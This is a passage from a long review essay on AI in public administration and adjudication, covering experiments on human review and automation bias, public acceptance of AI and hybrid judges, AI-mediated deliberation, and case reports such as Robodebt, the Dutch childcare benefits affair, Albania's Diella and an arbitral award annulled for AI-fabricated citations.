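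The assistant first picks out quotations and tables from the case file, and the software confirms that they appear there. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted passages. A file averages 55 pages, so finding the date of a debtor's last payment can take a while, but checking a quoted date takes seconds. Students saved the most time on requirements that involved this kind of search, and less when they had to trace who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

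The assistant may have worked when the explanations in Green's review did not because readers can check whether a quotation supports an answer. An account of how a model reached its answer can sound convincing without giving them anything to check. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted its wrong answers on points that students without it got right.

The study is much better evidence that AI improves human review than that human reviewers improve on the AI's judgments. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. The students added roughly one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this gain was statistically significant. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's attorneys have.

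The disability agency could use such a tool to check whether a claimant attended a medical examination. It would help less in deciding whether a panic attack was good cause for missing one, because no line in the file settles that. Citations also can't reveal what the system overlooked. If it misses a doctor's handwritten letter and reports that it found no evidence of good cause, the reviewer has to read the whole file to discover the mistake.

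Colorado's unemployment insurance agency tested AI on a more open-ended task, suggesting questions for staff to ask claimants and employers about why a job had ended. In a randomised trial, Magesh and colleagues found that staff who used the system worked no better or faster than staff who worked without it under the same test conditions. Without that comparison, the system would have looked successful, because staff rated it highly and its results were better than the agency's past work.

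AI can also check people's work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system that flags specific mistakes in caseworkers' decisions for an experienced colleague to check before any money goes out. Choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. The result depends on several assumptions, including that 80% of flags are right and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors flagged, compared with 50% when they have to search for errors themselves. The simulation shows how valuable a good flagging system would be, but nobody has yet shown that one would perform this well.

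### Cases without an agreed right answer

The error arithmetic depends on somebody knowing which decisions are correct. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o on a case where the correct decision is disputed, an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A military leader had been convicted of aiding war crimes, and the question was whether the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at those crimes. Half of the judges saw a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the rest saw one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was described either as a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or as one who mocked the court.

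The judges did not consistently follow the precedent, and they were more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times, and it generally followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Even when told to consider sympathy, it mentioned his later good works but dismissed them. Twelve of 14 further tests with other models and settings also gave results closer to those of law students than of judges, although a few newer models did respond to sympathy.

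Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, because law students had decided the case in much the same way and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. They think the judges' willingness to depart from a rule may prevent harsh or absurd results.

Their argument shows that judging involves more than following rules closely, but students could still have been right about this case. Remorse after a war has little obvious bearing on what "specifically directed" means, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might treat it as evidence of what the defendant had intended. Some of the judges' behaviour is also hard to defend as wise discretion. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured conviction, though this may just reflect the small sample. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written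 reasons, so if it influenced them, the prosecution had no way to contest it.

Discretion can also make outcomes depend on which judge hears a case. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026). Two magistrates with similar cases reached the same result only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A single magistrate was consistent in 76% of similar cases. Some of the variation may be justified, because court data leave out details that come up at a hearing. These decisions depend on human judgment, but a defendant has little reason to value that if another magistrate would have decided differently without justification.

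An AI would probably be more consistent, which is an advantage only if its reading of the law is acceptable.

### Whether accuracy can justify review

Most of these experiments were short, many used students or members of the public, and the participants knew they were in a study. None of the experiments shows how a reviewer behaves after signing 10,000 letters a year for five years. By then, the reviewer might have learned the system's weaknesses or stopped reading the letters.

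Even so, the results are enough to reject the general claim that human review makes AI decisions more accurate. Review can improve accuracy when the AI makes many errors, or when reviewers have time and can easily check its evidence. An agency that defends review only as a way to improve accuracy should measure how often its reviewers miss the AI's errors and how often they overturn its correct decisions. It should be willing to stop routine review if reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct, which will happen more often as AI improves.

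Keeping reviewers even then requires another reason. Many people prefer human involvement, but that alone may not justify 2,340 extra mistakes. Better reasons are that a person should acknowledge a grave refusal, that someone with authority should be able to depart from a rule, or that officials need to practise judgment to govern the system. These reasons do not depend on reviewers being more accurate, but they do require reviewers to form their own opinions. Automation bias therefore weakens these reasons as well as the argument that review improves accuracy.

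One remedy would be for reviewers to decide a claim before they see the AI's draft. The agency's ten reviewers have time to do this for at most 24,000 of the 100,000 claims. If they could then overrule the AI, some claimants would get a worse decision than the AI would have given them, and the agency would have to explain why having a human judge the claim justified that.

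## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept AI-made judgments

An agency that kept human reviewers mainly because people wanted them would need to know how much people want them, and why. Psychologists have two main explanations of why people care about procedural justice, the fairness of the way an authority reaches its decisions. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want control over the outcome, since claimants who can present evidence or appeal have a better chance of getting the allowance. In 1988 E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people care about standing and respect. When the agency listens to a claimant, she learns that it regards her as someone who counts, and she may value this even if she loses.

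These explanations lead to different advice about AI. If people want appeals and human reviewers only as protection against mistakes, they should care less about them as AI becomes more accurate, but greater accuracy would not replace them if people want them as signs of respect. The respect explanation resembles Susienka's argument about recognition, but it is about what people want, while hers is about what they are owed.

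### What job seekers choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the control explanation on 1,919 American job seekers. Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied in who made the decision, in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and in whether they offered four procedural features, such as an appeal. The researchers set all these attributes at random, so they could calculate how much each one changed people's choices, averaged over the others.

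| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
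| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

Having a human make the decision therefore affected people's choices about as much as 200 fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants. The bias audit had the least effect, perhaps because an individual applicant can't use it.

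Appeals provide the clearest test of the control explanation. The effect of an appeal averaged 15.6 points, and it differed by 0.1 points between a system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejected 30%. If applicants valued an appeal only for the mistakes it might reverse, the effect should have roughly tripled, from about 8 points to about 23.

A study that is too small or too noisy can also miss a real change. Wang and colleagues therefore decided, before examining the data, to treat changes of up to 5 points as negligible. They then checked whether the plausible range for each change lay within 5 points of zero. For appeals, the range was −2.0 to +2.2, which passed this equivalence test. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed.

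Human involvement raised a system's chances by 28.5 points when the error rate was 10%, 28.9 when it was 20% and 23.9 when it was 30%. The estimated fall between 10% and 30% was 4.6 points, but it could plausibly have been as large as 6.7, so the researchers could not call it negligible. Under the control explanation, the effect would have grown, because a human should be more useful when the AI makes more mistakes. Respondents may have reasoned that a human who still lets the system reject 30% of qualified people isn't much help. But the fall was not statistically significant in a different model, so it is weak evidence that people value human involvement less as errors rise.

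Respondents also liked systems in which AI screens applicants first almost as much as systems in which a human decides every case, even though applicants whom the AI screens out never reach a human. The gap was only 3 points, and it did not grow when the AI made more mistakes. If respondents wanted a human mainly to catch wrongful rejections, the gap should have been much larger.

These results count against the idea that people want procedure only to correct mistakes, but they don't establish that people want it as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues note that applicants may doubt that appeals work at a firm whose system makes many errors, which would cancel out their greater need for an appeal. Respondents may also have simplified the task by giving each good feature a fixed number of points and adding them up, since they spent about five minutes on the whole survey, judging by their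 pay. They would then value an appeal equally at every error rate, even if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes.

Older experiments support the respect explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. They also cite evidence that people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed are too small to improve them much. This suggests that some of the control people want is symbolic. An agency could exploit this by holding hearings that never change its decisions.

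### Disapproving and applying anyway

The same job seekers rated on a five-point scale whether an employer has the right to make hiring decisions with AI and whether they would apply to an employer that did. Their ratings averaged 2.85 for the employer's right and 3.24 for applying. About 150 people, or 7.8% of the sample, doubted that employers had the right but intended to apply anyway. Since 35% of the respondents were unemployed, some probably felt they couldn't be selective. An employer that receives many applications therefore can't conclude that applicants accept its methods.

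It is equally hard to infer behaviour from disapproval. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Many of them may apply anyway when they need a job, and some may never find out that the employer uses AI.

Respondents in the experiment could also pick a system with an appeal without having to fill in a form, wait six weeks or risk a second rejection. Nearly everyone might want the disability agency to offer appeals even if only a tenth of the people it refused used one. Unlike a job seeker, a claimant can't take her application to another agency, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people in that position would want the same things.

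### From robot judges to human signatures

Early experiments tested whether people rate the same decision differently if they think a machine made it. For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) showed 572 members of a German online panel the European Union's annual budget in April 2019. Everyone saw the same pie chart, but the accompanying text attributed the budget to politicians, to an AI system, or to politicians who had passed what an AI suggested.

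Respondents were less willing to accept the budget if AI alone had decided it, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and they considered the process less fair and appropriate. When politicians had passed the AI's suggestion, ratings of fairness and acceptance did not differ significantly from those for politicians acting alone. Respondents thought citizens had less influence under this mixed arrangement, though they rated citizens' influence at only 1.9 out of 5 even under the existing one. The panel was not representative of the public, and 59% had a tertiary education.

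*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes similar experiments on how people view human and AI judges. About 6,000 American adults rated human judges 4.4 out of 7 on average for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly less than 4, according to Innovation Origins. An AI judge that offered a hearing and gave interpretable decisions scored as well as a human judge who did neither. A ministry could therefore reduce the difference by improving the AI judge's procedure, but a human judge who offered the same procedure would still score higher.

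The latest experiments suggest a much easier way to close the gap, which is to have a human review the algorithm's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the reviewer eliminated the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 participants, also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much as they viewed human ones.

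Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues ran a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, where the judiciary has been willing to test digital tools. People saw an AI law clerk's influence on a case as no less legitimate than a human clerk's, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*. Because clerks only advise, this suggests that people accept a good deal of AI influence when a judge makes the final decision.

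Token human review can make a flawed system seem legitimate, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". If claimants responded like the participants in these experiments, the disability agency would have seemed no less fair to them after it went from 42 reviewers to ten, even though their claims were no longer read carefully.

Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The reason is uncertain, but Black liberals may expect less from a judge's review than other people do. An institution that looked only at the overall rating would overlook the people who remained unconvinced.

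Acceptance also depends on what the AI is judging. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found more support for AI that checks whether people comply with moral rules than for AI that makes moral decisions. AI's average preference score was 47 for checking and 34 for deciding. When discussing checking, participants more often said that an AI has no ulterior motives; when discussing deciding, they more often said that each moral situation is unique. Claimants might similarly trust an AI to check their income against a limit but not to decide whether a panic attack was a good cause for missing an examination.

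*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that they see as adding to human abilities and to be more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgment. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and only 12% used survey experiments, so most of them could not isolate what caused people's attitudes.

### More trust and less control

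People can like what AI does for a government and still feel that they have lost something. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some described how officials do the work now, and others described how AI could do it and the advantages of using it.

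Reading about AI and its benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale (0.36 standard deviations). It also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points (0.25 standard deviations). Both effects appeared in all three areas.

Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three warnings: that the government might become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge AI decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI reached its decisions. Each warning lowered trust below its level for human officials. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 for officials to about 5.4, an increase of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, and between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

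Wuttke and colleagues think governments risk "failure by success," in which efficient services win support for AI at first, but wider use then makes people aware of its dangers. Their experiment could only imitate this process by telling people about the dangers, so it can't show whether years of using AI services would make people more or less worried.

The comparison was also uneven, because only the descriptions of AI emphasised benefits. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a description of officials who had become just as quick might have raised trust as much. None of the descriptions warned that human officials can also be hard to challenge, as Juan DeJesus found when New York stopped his payments. This unevenness is less likely to explain the effect on control, which appeared even when participants read only about AI's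 benefits.

### A machine that looks for agreement

AI can also help people take part in decisions. In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients. Public consultation produced a new algorithm that doctors and patients praised, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to explain why they want to speed up public deliberation.

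Their example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winner, or several of the leading statements for a real vote.
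4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce new ones.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The preference was modest, but the AI took seconds while the human mediators took minutes. Groups also disagreed less after using the AI, but not after unmediated discussion. The team replicated its findings in a demographically representative British sample.

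The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question what this agreement is worth. They argue that participants may trust the system because they mistake its design choices for objectivity, according to the summary in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Suppose four members of a group give one statement 9 out of 10 and the fifth gives it 2, while another statement gets 7 from the four and 6 from the fifth. A system that maximises average support picks the first statement, which averages 7.6 against 6.8, while one that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. Someone has to choose the rule before the group meets. Tessler and colleagues explored both rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, and they agree that the choice determines how much weight minorities get.

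Others object to agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Participants may have found wording they could all accept without resolving their disagreements.

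People may also avoid deliberations that use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one that relied on people, and they expected it to be of lower quality. As *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes, that study did not test what an AI mediator produces, so experience with one might change their minds. But the reluctance was greatest among people who were already sceptical of AI, and if they stay away, the mediator will find common ground only among people who are more favourable to it.

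### Whether losers accept a decision

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they didn't get what they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 Americans to test whether AI could increase losers' consent. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Every participant then saw all three decisions go against them.

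Before voting, about half the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers assigned about half the participants to explore, after voting, a map of other people's predicted positions. They could click on a person to read a short biography and hear recorded passages from that person's interview. Some participants did both activities, and some did neither.

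The map increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. It also seemed to make people more willing to abide by the decision (by 0.34), though the evidence was weaker. Participants who used the map saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect, two effects the Habermas Machine study had not measured. Their support for the proposals hardly changed, and they were not significantly more willing to talk to the people they had heard.

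The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. It also weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. One of them said they felt heard when a vote went their way but not when it failed. An agency might therefore disappoint the claimants it refuses more if it first invites them to tell their stories at length.

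Participants without the map saw little more than the result and a brief justification, so almost any credible account of other people's reasons might have helped. The experiment could not separate the effect of the recorded voices from that of the biographies or the display of support. It was also small, and the participants had no wages at stake.

The researchers made every participant lose by fixing each result in advance and choosing the people on the map to match it. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. Some participants suspected that the percentages were invented, but one was reassured by hearing their own interview on the map. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had selected them to create a false majority. This was reasonable in a study of people who lose, but its most important lesson for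 legitimacy is that a ministry could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. The losers' trust would rise even though nobody had counted their votes.

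## Case reports from agencies, courts and governments

Participants in these experiments lost nothing when a machine decided against them. In Australia and the Netherlands, governments used automated systems to claim money from benefit recipients who often did not owe it. Official inquiries later worked out how this had happened. The Australian system did simple arithmetic and the Dutch one scored applications for risk, so neither was advanced AI.

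### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used a computer program to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The benefit due depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only their earnings for the whole year, so the program spread those earnings evenly across all the fortnights. Suppose a waiter earned A$26,000 in six months, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other six. His income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. He had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the program treated the A$1,000 as income he had failed to report.

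Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for records. Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and usually no official checked whether the debt was real. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements that could be years old. Early letters left out the phone number of the team responsible. If someone didn't reply, the department relied on the average.

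Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings, but it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other recipients never heard of them.

The government stopped using the method in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By the court's later count, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Under a 2021 settlement, it repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million, which included legal costs. The A$112 million would come to less than A$300 each if shared equally among those who had paid. In 2023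 a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

These people had standing in the sense that they could put their case to an impartial tribunal and win. But each win cancelled only that person's debt and left the rule in place, and most recipients had no practical way to learn that the rule was wrong.

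### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to pick out applications for childcare allowance that were likely to contain mistakes. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials examined the high-scoring applications themselves, but the model's output did not show why it had selected a family.

Officials therefore still made the decisions, but they applied the rules with extreme severity. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs could lose the whole year's allowance. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €300, she had to repay the full €10,000. In some fraud investigations, the authority stopped payments to every family that used a particular childcare agency and left the parents to show they had done nothing wrong. It refused ordinary repayment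 plans to parents it considered grossly negligent.

Parents could object and then go to court, but the authority did not always give them or the judges the complete file. The highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, but many had not yet been paid for further losses, such as a home or a business.

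Unlike most of the Australians, the Dutch parents had an official who looked at their file before deciding. They could also go to court, as the Australians could go to a tribunal, but for years neither the officials nor the courts protected them. The officials and judges had standing to decide, but they used it to enforce a rule under which a small gap in the paperwork cost parents as much as fraud.

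A current AI system would probably notice that a waiter's earnings were uneven and ask him why. But making the system more intelligent does not determine who loses when evidence is missing. If the disability agency presumes that a missed examination was deliberate, a woman who missed hers because of a panic attack and never saw a doctor will lose her claim, however well the system understands her. People set that presumption, and a more capable system could apply it to more people at less cost.

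### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised it would free public tenders from corruption. More than a year later, Diella still had no power to award a contract. In a speech published on the government Media and Information Agency's page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on a new electronic procurement system was only about to start. Diella is supposed to oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids, and to assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers. According to the same page, people will continue to make the decisions.

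The starting date is unclear. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the Media and Information Agency, gives the economy minister's target as autumn of next year, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) gives it only as "within the autumn".

Politicians contested Diella before any bidder did. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that provided for the virtual minister. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and bypassed the constitutional guarantees for appointing a minister.

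The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the full announcement, in which the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In the full reasons, which followed on 9 November, the judges explained that Diella is a program without legal capacity that the government uses to process procurement data, and that it is neither an official nor a ministry. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply to it, as Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

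Diella's title therefore carries no authority, and a company that loses a tender should still be able to hold a human official responsible. But the ruling also made the title hard to challenge, because the judges held that the decrees laid down no general rule they could review, that the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between state bodies, and that there was no officeholder whose appointment they could examine. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force. A government can thus keep using such a title because the program does not legally hold the office.

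Who builds Diella matters more than its title. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the investigative journalism network of that name, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. The investigation is not a finding of guilt, but if bids do pass through Diella one day, bidders will need some way to check the people who maintain it.

### An AI arbitrator that waits for consent

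In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, opened its AI arbitrator to the public in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The AAA trained the system on its own past awards, including the arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

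The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and documents.
2. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that it has understood them.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the file.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

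If either party refuses, both get an ordinary arbitration. Parties who agree can correct the summary, an opportunity many benefits claimants lack, but they never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged. Showing them the draft with the final award would take very little effort and would let them compare the two.

*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. If one party in five were willing to try it and the parties chose independently, both would agree in only one dispute in 25. People in a dispute also tend to distrust whatever the other side proposes. The AAA now offers a simulator that predicts a result from one party's documents, hoping to make people more comfortable with the system. The simulator might also make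 agreement harder, since a party that expects to lose has a reason to refuse.

The advertised benefits come from tests. The AAA reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA has also said the system can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40% to 50%. Only a run of real cases could show which figure is more accurate, or how often the human arbitrator disagrees with the draft.

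### An arbitrator who used AI without asking

Michel Jeanniot, a Montreal arbitrator, used AI without any such agreement. Centre de Santé Osman, a residential care company, sought about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for a period when it had beds ready but no clients. Jeanniot heard the parties for half a day in July 2025. A month later he dismissed the claim because the company's association had filed it almost three years after the authority's refusal, and the contract allowed 90 days.

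After that, only a court could undo the award, and the company had no right to an ordinary appeal. The judge in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) explained that people who choose arbitration accept the arbitrator's findings, and that a court may not overturn an award merely because the reasoning is wrong or unreasonable. A court may annul an award only on a short list of grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure.

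The company and its association relied on that ground, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to generative AI. The award cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier award, none of which existed. The law firm Gleiss Lutz points out that Jeanniot had cited no other legal authority. In April 2026 the judge annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and adds that the judge did not forbid arbitrators to use AI for assistance. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

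The company regained its right to a human judgment, but it has not recovered its money, and a new arbitrator may also decide that the claim came too late. Its success depended on the AI's mistakes. If the system had found five real authorities and reasoned well from them, the company would probably never have discovered that a machine had written the reasoning. As AI improves, parties will lose this kind of evidence and will have to rely on arbitrators to disclose what they delegated.

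### AI in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have used software for years to transcribe hearings, find similar cases and draft documents. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using a system built on a large language model to help judges with most stages of a case, including drafting the judgment.

Judges in China formally keep full authority over their decisions. In an opinion of December 2022, the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, barred AI from deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for their judgments. The opinion also lets users decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, but this gives little protection to a litigant who doesn't know that the judge consulted AI.

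Some Chinese courts have also used software that compares a proposed sentence with those in similar cases and alerts the judge, and sometimes the judge's superiors, if it differs too much. This may protect defendants from erratic judges. Texas magistrates agreed with each other on bail about as often as they would by chance, which suggests that such judges are a real problem. But a judge who departs from the usual pattern because something in the case seems unusual may have to defend the decision to a superior who controls promotions, whereas following the pattern requires no explanation.

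The effect of this on judgments is much harder to establish. The opinion is good evidence of what China's highest court wants judges to do, but not of how often judges in Shenzhen reject a draft, which a litigant would need to know.

### A president and a chatbot

In October 2026 South Koreans argued over whether a president may consult an AI model. A president who does so delegates research or advice but still makes the decision and can ignore the answer. Citizens and opponents can respond as they would to any other political argument.

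A reporter for the South Korean news outlet AJP asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson whether researching a legal question with a chatbot differs from displaying its answer in public to support a political argument. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that people should always disclose where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warned that a chatbot may not have based its answer on the sources it cites, but said that anybody can look them up and see whether they agree with the answer. When she uses AI for something difficult, she prefers to ask several independent models, ideally from different countries.

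The public display seems more troubling than the research. A president could ask ten models the same question and show the public only the answer that suited him, and nobody would know about the other nine. He could also choose among law professors this way, but journalists and parliament can question a professor about an opinion, and a professor has a reputation to lose. If the president published every question and answer, his opponents could at least examine how he had asked.

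Bryson doubts that any simple form of surveillance could ensure good use, and thinks powerful people need to work within a network that holds them to account. The dispute is a small example of such a network. The public demanded to know whose judgment it was getting, even though no AI had decided anything.

### A caseworker with the final say

Cities in the Netherlands now publish registers of the algorithms they use, partly to restore trust. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes one city, given the pseudonym De Gemeente, that lists 18 systems in use. One of them, Avola, helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola is a "rule engine" that works through the conditions in the law and, like Robodebt, is not advanced AI. Legal experts first check that the engine's version of those conditions matches the text of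 the law.

According to the register, Avola only supports the caseworker, who has the final say. But a legal adviser from a civil society group noted that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in a report that quality assurance staff then check. If so, agreeing would be much less work than disagreeing. In the experiment on AI labels, people corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

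An applicant who is refused can complain to the city, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The applicant can also complain to the municipal ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints. The ombudsman would find that the city had tested Avola's legal rules before using it, but not what the tests involved. The register records that the city carried out two risk assessments, but not their results.

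De Troya and colleagues obtained one of these assessments, which asked how the city measured Avola's errors. City staff had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Nobody counted the errors, so if out-of-date records led Avola to reject 50 people, 50 caseworkers might each handle one complaint without anyone noticing the common cause.

That failure and the others in the study are imagined, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They worked with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. None took part as a caseworker or welfare applicant, so the study identifies weak points in the safeguards but does not show how caseworkers use their final say. One of the ombudsman's staff said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the researchers'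 map of the system.

### Consent and compulsion

A builder who dislikes the AAA's system can insist on an ordinary arbitrator, but a welfare applicant in De Gemeente cannot ask for a caseworker who doesn't use Avola, and Australians on benefits could not opt out of Robodebt. In these cases, the people with the most to lose had the least choice about being judged this way, as Stone and Mittelstadt would have predicted.

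After the decision, though, benefit recipients are in some ways better protected than people who consent to arbitration, who give up their appeal on the merits. Recipients made no such agreement and keep the protections of public law, including tribunals, courts, elected representatives and public inquiries. In Australia and the Netherlands, these eventually exposed the whole pattern of wrong decisions, which a private arbitration would not do. But that took years, during which people still had to support themselves.

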